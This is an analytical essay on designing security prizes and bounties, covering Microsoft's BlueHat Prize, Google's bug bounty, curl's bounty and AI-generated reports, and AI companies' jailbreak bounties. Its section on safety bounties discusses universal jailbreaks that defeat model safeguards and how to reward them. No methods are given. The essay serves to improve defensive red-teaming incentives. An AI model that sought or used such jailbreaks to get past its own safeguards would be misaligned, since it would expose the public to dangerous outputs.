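Entries for the BlueHat Prize closed on 1 April 2012. Less than four months later, the day before it announced the winners, Microsoft released a trial version of a security tool with four new checks taken from Fratric's work. If Microsoft had waited until the announcement to negotiate the right to use the idea, it could not have moved so quickly, and Fratric would have had a strong bargaining position. Prize sponsors should therefore state in the rules who owns each entry, including those that lose, and what the sponsor may do with it.

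Prize rules work better if they let the sponsor use every entry free of charge and leave entrants free to publish their ideas or license them to others. Exclusive ownership by the sponsor would undermine most of the reasons for offering the prize. Alert 3, a commercial security product in the HitmanPro line, used kBouncer's technique, and its customers would have lost that protection if Microsoft had owned the technique and kept it to itself. Letting entrants keep their rights probably attracts more of them too, since losing teams keep something of value.

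The rules also have to account for entrants' employers, which may not let them keep prize money. Three researchers at HP won $125,000 under a later Microsoft scheme, but HP's policy did not let them keep it, and they gave it to two universities and the Khan Academy, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Rewards HP Researchers for UAF Mitigation Bypasses*. A company that hopes to motivate individual engineers should ask early whether their employers would let them accept the money, because if not, public credit may be the only reward they can receive.

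### Getting the winner into use

Microsoft put the checks from ROPGuard into a preview of its Enhanced Mitigation Experience Toolkit (EMET), a free add-on that gave Windows programs extra protection. In *BlueHat Prize technology available in Tech Preview* (2012), the company boasted that it had gone from announcing the contest to protecting customers within a year. That was fast, but the preview protected only people who knew about EMET and chose to install a trial version.

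Microsoft adopted the runner-up's idea before the winner's. One likely reason is that ROPGuard's checks fitted easily into the existing tool, whereas kBouncer needed a component deep inside the operating system. Windows restricts changes to that part of the system, so Pappas's prototype had to check the log at a less secure point than he intended. Matt Miller, who wrote the judges' analysis, acknowledged that turning an interesting defensive idea into a finished product can be very hard.

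Before the contest opens, a sponsor can name the engineering team that will build the winning defence and reserve some of that team's time. The sponsor could also hold back part of the prize until the defence is in use. That would be unfair if the sponsor alone decided whether to use it, because the winner would lose money whenever the sponsor changed its product plans.

Microsoft also planned to publish information about the other entries, which would give losing entrants some publicity and let other companies look for ideas. Moussouris said the prize had also helped Microsoft discover talented people it might never have met otherwise, and had turned the attention of some leading experts on attack to defence. These are a sponsor's impressions from the day it announced the winners, and she gave no numbers.

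Pappas must have started his winning research before Microsoft announced the prize. He had been working on it for more than a year when he won, according to a news report that Vulners republished, and Microsoft had announced the prize slightly less than a year before his win. The prize may still have persuaded him to build a version for Windows.

### Retesting the winner

In August 2014, two papers at the same security conference confirmed the judges' doubts. In *Stitching the Gadgets*, Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2014) showed that attackers could get around kBouncer, ROPGuard, version 4.1 of EMET and two similar defences, even with little knowledge or access. They demonstrated this by rewriting real attacks so that the defences no longer detected them. In *ROP is Still Dangerous*, Carlini and Wagner (2014) introduced three new attack methods and used them to break kBouncer and a similar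 defence called ROPecker.

kBouncer and ROPGuard were vulnerable because they accepted any return that landed just after a call. A large program contains many such places, and an attacker can often build a working chain using only the code that follows them. A stricter defence would check that each return goes back to the particular call that started the function, but this generally takes more computing time.

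The prize money may still have been well spent, because these results show that skilled researchers could beat the defences, not that ordinary criminals did. SecurityWeek reported Microsoft's argument that EMET was meant to make attacks harder, slower and more expensive. A defence that stops most real attacks for two years may well be worth $50,000. To find out whether it did, the sponsor would need to count the attacks it stopped, and to plan how to collect those figures before releasing the defence.

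The sponsor should also pay for retesting, because the winner has little reason to look for faults in a defence that has already won. It could retest at fixed intervals and, for an AI safeguard, also whenever it releases a new model, since a filter that works for one model may fail on the next. Part of the prize could depend on the result. For instance, a winner might receive $150,000 immediately and another $50,000 if, a year later, a hired team that knows how the defence works still needs more than 200 hours to beat it. Requiring that nobody ever beat the defence would be a mistake, because most entrants would not expect to receive the extra $50,000.

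### Microsoft's later reward for defensive ideas

Microsoft replaced the contest with a standing offer in June 2013. It announced that it would pay $100,000 for a new technique that got past Windows' latest protections and up to $50,000 for a defensive idea. Internet News' *Microsoft Puts Money on the Table for Windows 8.1 Security Research* (2013) described the $50,000 offer, called the BlueHat Bonus for Defense, as a follow-up to the prize. But the top reward for a defence had fallen from $200,000 to $50,000, half the reward for an attack.

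According to SecurityWeek, the $50,000 was an extra payment for explaining how to block the attack the researcher had submitted. This has a clear advantage over the original prize, because each defensive idea comes with an attack to test it on. But someone with a good defence and no new attack gets nothing, and Microsoft meant the BlueHat Prize to encourage such people.

The known payments also favoured attack. In October 2013, the scheme's first $100,000 went to a researcher who had found a way around all of Windows 8's defences (Lemos, *Microsoft Rewards First $100,000 Bounty for Windows Security Break*, 2013). The clearest example of a payment for defence is the award to the HP researchers, reported in February 2015 (eWeek, *HP Awarded $125,000 Bug Bounty by Microsoft*, 2015). They received $100,000 for defeating two protections in Internet Explorer and $25,000 for describing how to block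 their methods. Microsoft still had not fixed the flaws more than 120 days after HP reported them, so paying for a defensive idea did not ensure that it would be used quickly.

DeMott, the third-placed BlueHat finalist, had also shown how to bypass protections in Microsoft's software that January. His case fits Moussouris's view that the same people are often good at attack and defence, and suggests that a single prize will not keep them working on defence while attack still brings rewards.

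Microsoft paid more than $20 million for reports of security flaws in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The cash Microsoft offered in the BlueHat Prize equals about 1.3% of that.

### How often sponsors pay out

If a company sets a demanding target for a prize, nobody may reach it. Cuéllar and colleagues list 18 inducement prizes and their outcomes, mostly as they stood in late 2024. Fifteen are from XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs large technology contests. The others are the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, DARPA's contest for self-driving cars, and the competitions on the data-science website Kaggle.

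| Outcome | Number of prizes | Years from start to award or closure |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor awarded the prize | 12 | 1 to 9, with a median of 3 |
| Sponsor awarded part of the prize | 1 | 5 |
| Contest closed without an award | 2 | 7 and 11 |
| Contest still open | 3 | Not yet known |

Cuéllar and colleagues' list of 18 prizes can't establish a typical success rate, because the US government alone has supported more than 1,300 inducement prizes. They take the list as evidence of high success rates, and 12 full awards among 15 finished contests does look impressive, but they chose the examples themselves and want to create more prizes. The list also counts Kaggle's hundreds of competitions as a single success. None of the prizes was mainly about computer security or AI safety, where a sponsor can't judge success just by watching, as it can when a spacecraft flies or a car finishes a course.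 An award also shows only that somebody met the rules, which can happen without solving the underlying problem, as it did with the BlueHat Prize.

The median of three years understates how long prizes take, because it leaves out the contests that ended without a full award. Including them raises the median to four years, which is also the median for XPRIZE's nine full awards alone. Kaggle's and DARPA's contests each produced a first award within about a year, and Netflix's took three years.

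Like a long grant, a prize that takes four years may produce a defence for AI systems that are no longer in use. Microsoft kept its prize to about one year by setting a closing date and paying for the best entry it had by then, but it had no assurance that this entry would be good enough. A company that insists on a minimum standard should also set an end date and decide in advance what happens to the money if nobody qualifies. The company could use it for grants to the most promising teams.

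### Retroactive prizes

A sponsor that can't describe the defence it wants may prefer to reward good work after it is done. Waiting also gives attackers time to test the work. If Microsoft had waited until late 2014 to choose the best defence of 2012, its judges could have read two published papers on kBouncer's weaknesses.

The Corrigibility Research Fund is a small charitable fund that offers grants and retroactive prizes for AI safety research. Max Harms, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, manages it as an unpaid volunteer. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), it planned to distribute at least $200,000 that year, about half of it in prizes. Harms looks for good papers and posts himself, so researchers do not apply for prizes, though anyone can send him suggestions. The same work can win more than once. He argues that prizes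 reward results he can see and spare researchers from having to apply. He also thinks they sometimes buy more research per dollar than grants, because many people may try to win.

By the end of September 2026, the fund had announced $75,000 in prizes for about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) gave $14,000 of this to Rubi Hudson for a paper on how to give AI systems goals that allow people to change them later. He deliberately passed over several of the field's most important thinkers so that his limited budget would go to people still establishing themselves. He hoped to award more than $60,000 in December.

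It is too early to judge what the prizes have achieved, but some difficulties are already clear. Paying for finished work can only encourage later work, and only by people who expect the sponsor to pay again. The fund had announced prizes for research from 2026, yet Hudson's paper came out in 2025, before the fund existed. Harms wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large, and admits that the current ones are more improvised than he would like.

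Regular prizes matter because researchers have more reason to work towards a prize they can count on. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a fund will still be paying next year, and a 10% chance of winning $14,000 if it is. The prize is worth $700 to her on average, which is unlikely to persuade her to spend six months on a new subject. If she were sure that the fund would continue and the prize were $100,000, it would be worth $10,000. As with long grants, a company can make its promise convincing by giving the money to an independent body in advance.

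A company also has to notice the work it wants to reward. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms says he is embarrassed to have missed Hudson's paper when it first appeared. If a specialist in a small field can miss one of the papers he most admires, a company rewarding defensive work across all of AI should not rely on one person's reading. It could invite nominations and ask engineers which defences they use.

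Relying on one person has other risks. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* describes the awards as reflecting a single perspective, and in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* Harms says he had never made grants before. To limit favouritism, he can't give money to himself, his family or anyone who currently works at MIRI, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses the fund, must approve each payment. But these rules also prevent good work by his colleagues from winning. A company would face the same problem on a larger scale if it excluded its contractors and research partners, and might do better to let independent judges decide those cases.

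Like other prizes, retroactive ones are of little use to people who can't afford to do the research. The fund received over 100 grant applications asking for about $2.5 million, but could fund only eight of them, with $132,000 in total. Hudson's research group received one of these grants, worth $20,000. Harms intends a grant to start a project and a prize to support it further if it goes well.

Private investors could in principle pay researchers up front in return for a share of any prize, and the fund says it would welcome such arrangements. For example, an investor might pay a researcher $10,000 now for half of any future prize. If the investor expects a 40% chance of a $60,000 prize, that half is worth $12,000 on average, which is more than the investor paid, and the researcher has money to live on. But the fund's prizes so far average only about $6,000 per team, so a half share would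 return about $3,000 of the $10,000 even if the team were certain to win.

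## Bounties for reported flaws

Microsoft spent $20 million in a year on bounties, which work differently from its BlueHat Prize. The company publishes how much it pays for each kind of flaw, and it has to read every report it receives.

### From report to repair

Google runs one of the largest bounty schemes, which paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google sets the rewards. A published table gives the maximum reward for each type of flaw, depending on how sensitive the affected system is. Under the rules of July 2024, a researcher who found a way to run their own code on Google's most sensitive servers could earn up to $101,010. The same type of flaw in a minor product that Google had acquired was worth between $1,337 and $5,000. Reviewers then adjust the payment for how easily an attacker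 could exploit the flaw and how good the report is.

When a report arrives, a security engineer triages it by trying to reproduce the flaw and judging how serious it is, which can take a couple of weeks. Many reports go no further, often because the product is working as intended or somebody has already reported the flaw. If the engineer accepts the report, the product team receives a bug to fix and a panel decides on the reward, usually within two or three weeks. A security engineer later checks that the fix works.

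Rewards are the most visible cost of a bounty program, but handling reports may cost more. Most reports to Google don't lead to a bug for a product team to fix. Daniel Stenberg founded curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, and still leads its development. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, he writes that at one stage 65.3% of reports to curl did not describe even an ordinary bug. When a report does describe a real flaw, his team also has to fix it, work out which versions contain it, publish a warning and keep talking to the person who reported it.

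Suppose that checking a report takes three hours and an engineer's hour costs $100 (both figures are invented). If 15% of reports are real, the company checks almost seven reports for each real flaw, at a cost of $2,000. If the share falls to 5%, it checks 20 reports at a cost of $6,000, so each real flaw costs $4,000 more even though the published rewards haven't changed. The extra checking also takes time from people who would otherwise be repairing flaws.

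### Google's reward increase of July 2024

Earlier studies of bounties could rarely show whether higher rewards caused better reports. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward from $31,337 to $101,010, after barely changing its rewards since 2013. Wang and colleagues, who all held positions at Google, used the company's private records to study what happened after the increase.

The study compared the 18 months before the rewards rose with the six months from July to December 2024. The comparison ends there because 2025 brought higher rewards at other companies and a surge in AI tools for finding flaws. The programme whose rewards rose covered Google's main products and cloud services, and supplied 957 flaws from 487 researchers. Two other programmes, one for abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software, kept similar rewards throughout and supplied 367 flaws from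 199 researchers. The study counted each underlying flaw once, however many people reported it, and left out flaws found through special grants and in-person events.

The treated programme went from about 35 flaws a month to 48, a rise of 37%. The untreated programmes rose from 14.9 to 16.5, a change small enough to be due to chance. A simple comparison of averages suggests the rise in the treated programme was not due to chance (p = 0.007), but it doesn't account for any trend already under way.

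Wang and colleagues therefore ran stricter tests. They used a regression discontinuity test to check whether output jumped in July 2024, after allowing for the earlier trend, and a regression kink test to check whether the trend became steeper. Neither gave firm evidence of a change in the total. But a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after July fit better than a single line, favoured a change. The weak results may reflect the short period, since a serious flaw can take months to find.

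The evidence is stronger for the kinds of flaws Google most wanted reported. The monthly number of flaws reported in Tier 0, which covers its most sensitive systems, jumped by about two, and the trend became steeper. The trend also became steeper for reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good, which the study calls high merit, but there was no clear jump. Flaws of high or critical severity became more common on average, but none of the three stricter tests found a clear break in July.

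The researchers also compared the programme that raised its rewards with those that did not, month by month. The gap widened after the increase, but it did not widen when they repeated the comparison as if one of the other programmes had raised its rewards. Because there were only three programmes, they treat this as a visual check rather than a formal test.

### The price of an additional flaw

The next table uses the study's monthly counts and average payments. The cost of each additional flaw is the rise in the monthly bill divided by the rise in the number of flaws. The rows overlap because one flaw can be severe, well reported and in a Tier 0 system.

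| Type of flaw | Flaws per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Cost of each additional flaw | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | $11,500 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | $17,100 | About 0.25 (0.08 to 0.65) |
| High merit | 1.50 → 5.66 | $5,064 → $11,567 | $13,900 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
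| Tier 0 | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | $17,600 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

Google's monthly bill for flaws of high or critical severity rose by roughly $93,200, from about $22,600 to $115,900, and the company received 5.45 more of these flaws a month. Each additional flaw therefore cost about $17,100, more than twice the average payment, because the higher price also applied to flaws that researchers would have reported at the old one. About $52,000 of the increase went to the 9.88 flaws a month that Google was already getting.

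These figures assume that the larger rewards caused the whole rise, so the true cost is higher if some of the additional flaws would have been reported anyway. They also leave out the cost of triage and repair. Even so, $17,100 is cheap for a flaw that would have let somebody read millions of people's email, though not if Google's own engineers would have found it a month later. The study doesn't show how often they would have.

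Elasticity is the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in reward. It was 0.21 for all flaws, so doubling the average payment would bring in about a fifth more. It was 7.24 for Tier 0. Wang and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because researchers were already finding most of the easy flaws, while skilled people had spare capacity to look for hard ones but hadn't been paid enough to do so.

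They also distinguish professional researchers, for whom bounties are a major source of income, from incidental ones, who come across a flaw while using a product. Incidental researchers need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a bigger reward won't make them come across more flaws. Most participants are incidental, which would help explain the low overall figure.

Part of the difference comes from small counts. The Tier 0 figure is based on six flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. If researchers had happened to find 12 in the first period, with the same average payments, the elasticity would have been about 3.2 instead of 7.24. The interval of 2.20 to 32.44 reflects this chance variation. It supports the claim that Tier 0 output rose proportionally more than payments, but a company can't use 7.24 to forecast its own results. The interval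 for high-merit reports includes values below 1, so the same claim is uncertain for them.

The intervals don't cover every source of error. The study measures Google's average payment rather than its advertised rewards, and that average also rises when better reports come in. It rose by 76% even in the untreated programmes, where Google had not raised rewards. Google also redrew the columns of its reward table in July 2024, so reviewers may have sorted older and newer flaws into tiers slightly differently.

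Some of the new effort seems to have come from elsewhere in the programme. After the change, the share of all flaws found in Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary products, fell by 15 percentage points. That shift suits a company that cares mainly about its most sensitive systems, but a company that wants broader coverage should watch for it.

### Veterans and newcomers

Higher rewards could draw more work from existing participants or attract new ones. Wang and colleagues counted as veterans everyone who had submitted a report before the rewards increased. Veterans found fewer flaws in total afterwards, but some always drop out, and the decline was no steeper than usual. They were still the main source of the rise in high-value flaws, which suggests that they turned to harder targets.

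Newcomers reported a larger share of all flaws than in the previous six months or in the same months of 2023, but the number of newcomers did not rise much. Google had attracted a few very productive people, some of whom may have moved over from other companies' bounties. If so, part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense, and the effect on security as a whole was smaller than the effect on Google.

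A company with a limited budget could follow Google in raising rewards for flaws in its most sensitive products and leaving rewards for the least sensitive much the same. Higher rewards had only a weak effect on the total number of flaws reported. But a smaller company shouldn't expect the response Google got, because few professionals already know its products.

### Limits on the causal claim

Wang and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other explanations. Google keeps adding code, so the supply of flaws changes from month to month. They knew of no big increase in any major competing bounty during the study, but could not check every programme or the brokers who buy a narrower range of flaws for use in attacks.

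Google's cloud services also complicate the results because they got their own programme in October 2024, with similar rewards and some publicity. When the researchers excluded cloud flaws, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. The announcement of the cloud programme may have caused much of the overall rise. Alternatively, the increase may have disappeared because a large grant that Google offered its best bug hunters in December drew them away from ordinary bounty work.

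The effect may also fade. The total number of flaws kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit flaws tapered off later in the year, possibly because researchers had already found the easier ones. A company that doubles its rewards should plan for a burst of reports followed by a decline, and judge the result over more than six months.

### curl's bounty

Google has staff to triage the reports its rewards attract, but curl has a security team of seven. The project opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others. Most of the time, the rewards came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled industry fund that has since paused. By the time curl's bounty closed, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or roughly $1,150 each, according to Stenberg in *The pressure*. He considers the bounty a success for most of its run.

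Then AI tools made it easy to produce convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. Maintainers could reject earlier bad reports quickly, but a long, well-written one can take hours. Curl had confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received, but in 2025 that share fell below 5%. The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026. In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems in bad faith.

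The share of reports that described real security flaws then recovered without any money on offer. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that it had reached 15% or 16% by April, and that more of the remaining reports described real bugs that were not security flaws.

| Period | Cash reward | Where people reported | Volume of reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Lower | Above 15% |
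| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than double earlier years | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fell | No figure published |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

The timing is stronger evidence that paying attracted rubbish reports than that ending payment stopped them. curl changed its reporting platform on the day it stopped paying, and Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 February 2026 that he could not tell whether reports had fallen because the money had gone or because people had not yet found the new address. Some AI-generated rubbish had already reached that address. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the project needed, such as private comments within the team.

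AI tools also improved over the same months. In April, almost every report still involved AI, but most were now good. When Stenberg informally asked other open-source projects, people from more than two dozen said they had seen the same trend. One of those projects was Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, runs its own bounty. Better tools could therefore have raised the share of curl's reports that were confirmed even if curl had kept paying bounties.

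Money can't fully explain the flood of reports to curl either. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that money mattered a great deal, but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than the others.

The curl case does show that a famous project can receive plenty of good reports without paying for them. A researcher can still gain a reputation by finding a flaw in curl, and with an AI tool the search takes little effort. An obscure program offers much less recognition, so its owner shouldn't assume that researchers would keep reporting flaws if the rewards stopped.

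Ending the bounty did not reduce the work for long either. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026 said that a report was arriving every 20 hours on average, and he later put the rate at four or five times that of 2024. He was spending nearly all his time on reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The team greatly enjoyed the pause, and no paying customer seems to have suffered from it.

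curl's release of 14 October 2026 fixed 22 security flaws, including the first it had rated high severity since 2023. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a researcher at Anthropic found that flaw with the company's scanner for open-source software. On 26 October, curl began requiring people to report minor flaws publicly so that more volunteers could help check and fix them. Stenberg regrets that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but he sees no way to avoid it.

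Other projects might prefer to keep paying bounties and filter the reports. People often suggest a small entry fee, but Stenberg thinks international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would put off some people with real findings. A company could instead require a program that reproduces the flaw before anyone reads the report, and limit how many unproven reports a newcomer can submit. Requiring a program is a weaker filter than it was, because AI now produces such programs easily, but it still moves work from the reviewer to the person who wants the reward.

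### Paying for discovery tools

Before AI became a factor, some researchers doubted that paying for individual flaws was the best use of a security budget. In 2015 Moussouris, by then chief policy officer at HackerOne, worked with Michael Siegel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others on a model of the market for undisclosed flaws. Facebook funded the university research. Moussouris described the work in HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*.

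The model used system dynamics, a method that tracks how quantities grow and shrink over time, to study the attackers' stockpile, meaning the flaws that attackers know about and the software's maker does not. The stockpile grows when attackers find or buy a flaw and shrinks when defenders happen to find and repair a flaw that is already in it. In the model, repairing 100 flaws that no attacker knew about does not change the stockpile.

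Such overlaps were rare in the model, at 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature software, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. If those percentages apply to the flaws that defenders find, 100 repairs would remove nine flaws from the attackers' stockpile in a new product and about one in an old one. Having more people look for flaws helped somewhat, especially with new software. Better tools for finding flaws shrank the stockpile faster, and Moussouris advised companies with mature products to pay for such tools as well. The Internet Bug Bounty then began to offer rewards for them.

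Moussouris also argued that there is a limit to what defenders can pay for flaws. The security expert Dan Geer had proposed that the US government buy up flaws at six-figure prices. Moussouris replied that testers and developers would leave their salaried jobs to hunt for flaws, leaving nobody to fix them. She thought attackers' high prices don't have this effect, because their market is secret and many people refuse to sell to it.

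Google's top reward has been above $100,000 since 2024, and the early evidence shows a few productive newcomers rather than a mass departure from software jobs. But Google pays that sum only for the rarest flaws, while Geer's plan would have paid it routinely, so her objection still stands. Neither account of the model gives its equations or margins of error, and its percentages may depend heavily on assumptions. HackerOne also has a commercial interest because it sells bounty services, although a finding that bounties are not enough does little to promote them.

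AI has since supplied the better tools that Moussouris wanted. In October 2025, curl's team finished reviewing 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, had found in its code. About 15% were real and led to fixes, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 17 October. The security firm Trail of Bits, in some form of co-operation with OpenAI, reviewed curl for a week and found 22 issues. As of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

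In November 2026, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. The scanner greatly overstated the importance of the 41 real problems, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. It suggested fixes for several, but most of those fixes still needed human work. Eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg described the results.

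Attackers can use similar AI tools, and if both sides run them on the same code, they should find more of the same flaws. The overlap today is therefore probably higher than 0.8%. Stenberg has noticed that curl now receives detailed duplicate reports from people working separately, which also suggests a higher overlap, but nobody seems to have measured it again. A higher overlap would make each repair more valuable, but only if defenders finish the repair before an attacker uses the flaw.

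The advice to pay for tools should therefore be revised rather than dropped. Another tool that produces long lists of possible flaws would add to the work that overwhelmed curl's maintainers. A company could get more from rewarding tools that identify duplicate reports, rate severity accurately or test whether a proposed repair breaks anything. It could also pay more for reports that include a working repair and less for those that don't.

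### Safety bounties at AI companies

A safety bounty applies the same idea to harmful AI behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have launched new bounty programmes in recent years, but these differ in what they cover. Google's AI programme of October 2025 offered up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, for flaws such as one that lets an attacker make an AI assistant act against its user. It excluded merely getting a chatbot to produce forbidden text, which made it similar to an ordinary bug bounty.

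Anthropic and OpenAI have paid people for defeating their models' safeguards. They have mainly sought universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous questions. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for these, and in May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for ones that worked against safeguards it had not yet released. OpenAI offered $25,000 in 2025 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers.

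These sums are small compared with Google's $101,010. The gap is hard to justify by the value of the information, because a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do more harm than most software flaws. The gap may exist because few legitimate buyers compete for jailbreaks.

OpenAI's offer was also closer to an inducement prize than to a bounty, because only the first success earned the full amount. A standing payment for each distinct method would encourage people to report other methods too, but the rules would need to define "distinct" so that rewording the same trick doesn't earn a second payment.

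Companies have usually restricted who can take part. Anthropic invited participants to its 2024 and May 2025 schemes. OpenAI selected applicants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Companies have good reasons for these restrictions, since someone testing a safeguard against biological weapons may obtain dangerous instructions, and a published jailbreak can help people misuse the model before the company has fixed the flaw. But selection makes it harder to find unknown talent, which is one of the main attractions of a bounty. Permanent secrecy stops other companies from learning about weaknesses that their own models may share, and prevents researchers from using the work to build a reputation.

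Anthropic tried a more open approach in February 2025, when it let anyone attack a demonstration system for about a week. It reported that 339 people took part and that four got through all eight levels, for which it paid a total of $55,000. Only one of the four had what Anthropic counted as a universal jailbreak. Publishing the number of attackers as well as the number of successes makes such a result much more useful, because an unbroken safeguard is weak evidence of security if few people tried to break it.

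The companies could publish similar figures for their private schemes without revealing any methods. The most useful would be the number of valid reports, how long each repair took, and whether the original attack or a close variant still worked afterwards. That last check matters more for AI than for ordinary software, where a programmer can often remove a flaw by correcting a few lines, because blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working or make the model refuse more harmless questions.

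AI models can give different answers to the same request, so a safety bounty needs a rule for attacks that work only sometimes. The company might pay in full if an attack succeeds in at least eight of ten fresh attempts and pay less for a lower rate. It should choose the test questions itself and keep some hidden, so that a researcher can't collect the reward with a method that works only on the published ones.

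## Paying for repairs and maintenance

Reporting a software flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Spending most of the reward money on finding flaws made sense when that work was slow and required rare skills. AI tools have made finding flaws much easier, and repair now limits how much safer software gets.

Suppose the volunteers behind a free program have 40 hours a month for security, and need eight hours to check a real flaw, repair it and release the fix, so they can repair five a month. If AI tools raise the number of real reports from five to 50 a month, 45 will wait. Paying for another 40 hours of work a month would let the project repair ten, while a bigger bounty for finding flaws would only add to the reports waiting.

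Security firms and AI companies report that AI has made software flaws quicker to find, but that fixing them is still slow. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes an AI model that took less than a day to set up a testing system that the firm's engineers would have needed two or three weeks to build. The time-consuming work now is confirming a flaw, judging its severity and writing a patch that maintainers (the people who look after a program) will accept. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by the company's model took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

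The shortage is worst where volunteers do the repairs. Mozilla, which has paid staff, used the same model to find and fix 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which the company says was largely because they were fixing their own code.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

Ghost is free software for running blogs and newsletters. One of Anthropic's models found that a visitor who had not logged in could read anything in a Ghost site's database. The flaw (CVE-2026-26980), which Anthropic (2026) lists as critical, was an SQL injection, in which a program runs part of a visitor's input as a database command. The table shows the work such a flaw requires and who usually pays for it.

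| Step | Work required | Usual source of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find an input that the database treats as a command | Bounties; free AI scans |
| Verification | Repeat the attack on a test site, look for duplicate reports and judge severity | Company staff or hired security firms; often nobody for volunteer projects |
| Patch | Make the program treat the input as plain text, and add a test | Patch rewards; sometimes a share of the bounty |
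| Review | Check that the patch stops variants of the attack and breaks nothing | Grants for maintainers' time; often nobody |
| Release | Publish a new version and a warning, and repair older versions still in use | Grants for maintainers' time; often nobody |
| Installation | Get each site's owner to update | The site's owner |

The last step matters because publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. A site whose owner never updates remains open to attack, even though every public count lists the flaw as patched. Attackers have exploited the Ghost flaw, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a security company. It is one of only two flaws known to have been exploited among the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

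### The Internet Bug Bounty and its pause

The Internet Bug Bounty, which began in 2013, rewarded people for finding flaws in free software that many companies share. Its early money came from donors. *Internet Bug Bounty Raises New Funding to Improve Open-Source Security* (Kerner, 2017) reports that Facebook, the Ford Foundation and GitHub gave a total of $300,000 in 2017. In September 2021, HackerOne announced that companies running their own bounties on its platform could contribute part of their budgets, and suggested 10%. It pooled these contributions to set the rewards (HackerOne, 2021).

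The finder received 80% of each reward and the project 20%. The fund paid only after the project had repaired the flaw and published a warning. This kept the fund from paying for false reports, but volunteers still had to read and reject them. The project's share also depended on the size of the reward, not the work involved, so a project could earn more for a one-line fix to a critical flaw than for a month spent repairing a minor one.

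Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes a report that the scheme had awarded researchers more than $1.5 million. If that was the 80% share for finders, the remaining 20% for projects came to around $375,000 over 13 years. Projects may have received less, because a funding presentation by the Internet Bug Bounty lists paying them among its recent improvements.

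On 27 March 2026, the scheme stopped accepting new submissions but continued to process existing ones. HackerOne (2026) said AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them, and that it was reconsidering the incentives. Pausing rewards for discovery was a reasonable response to a growing queue, but it also ended the projects' 20% share of rewards for new flaws just as they had more reports to handle. It would have been better to keep that share and pay it separately.

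Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, had taken part since 2016 and had no budget to replace the money. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays for them, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

### Patch the Planet

The nearest thing to a successor is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI funds and HackerOne joined at its launch in June 2026. HackerOne presents the programme as suited to the new balance between finding bugs and fixing them (Sherrets and Singh, *Patch the Planet*). The programme pays for skilled labour instead of individual reports, so it does not replace the income that independent researchers lost.

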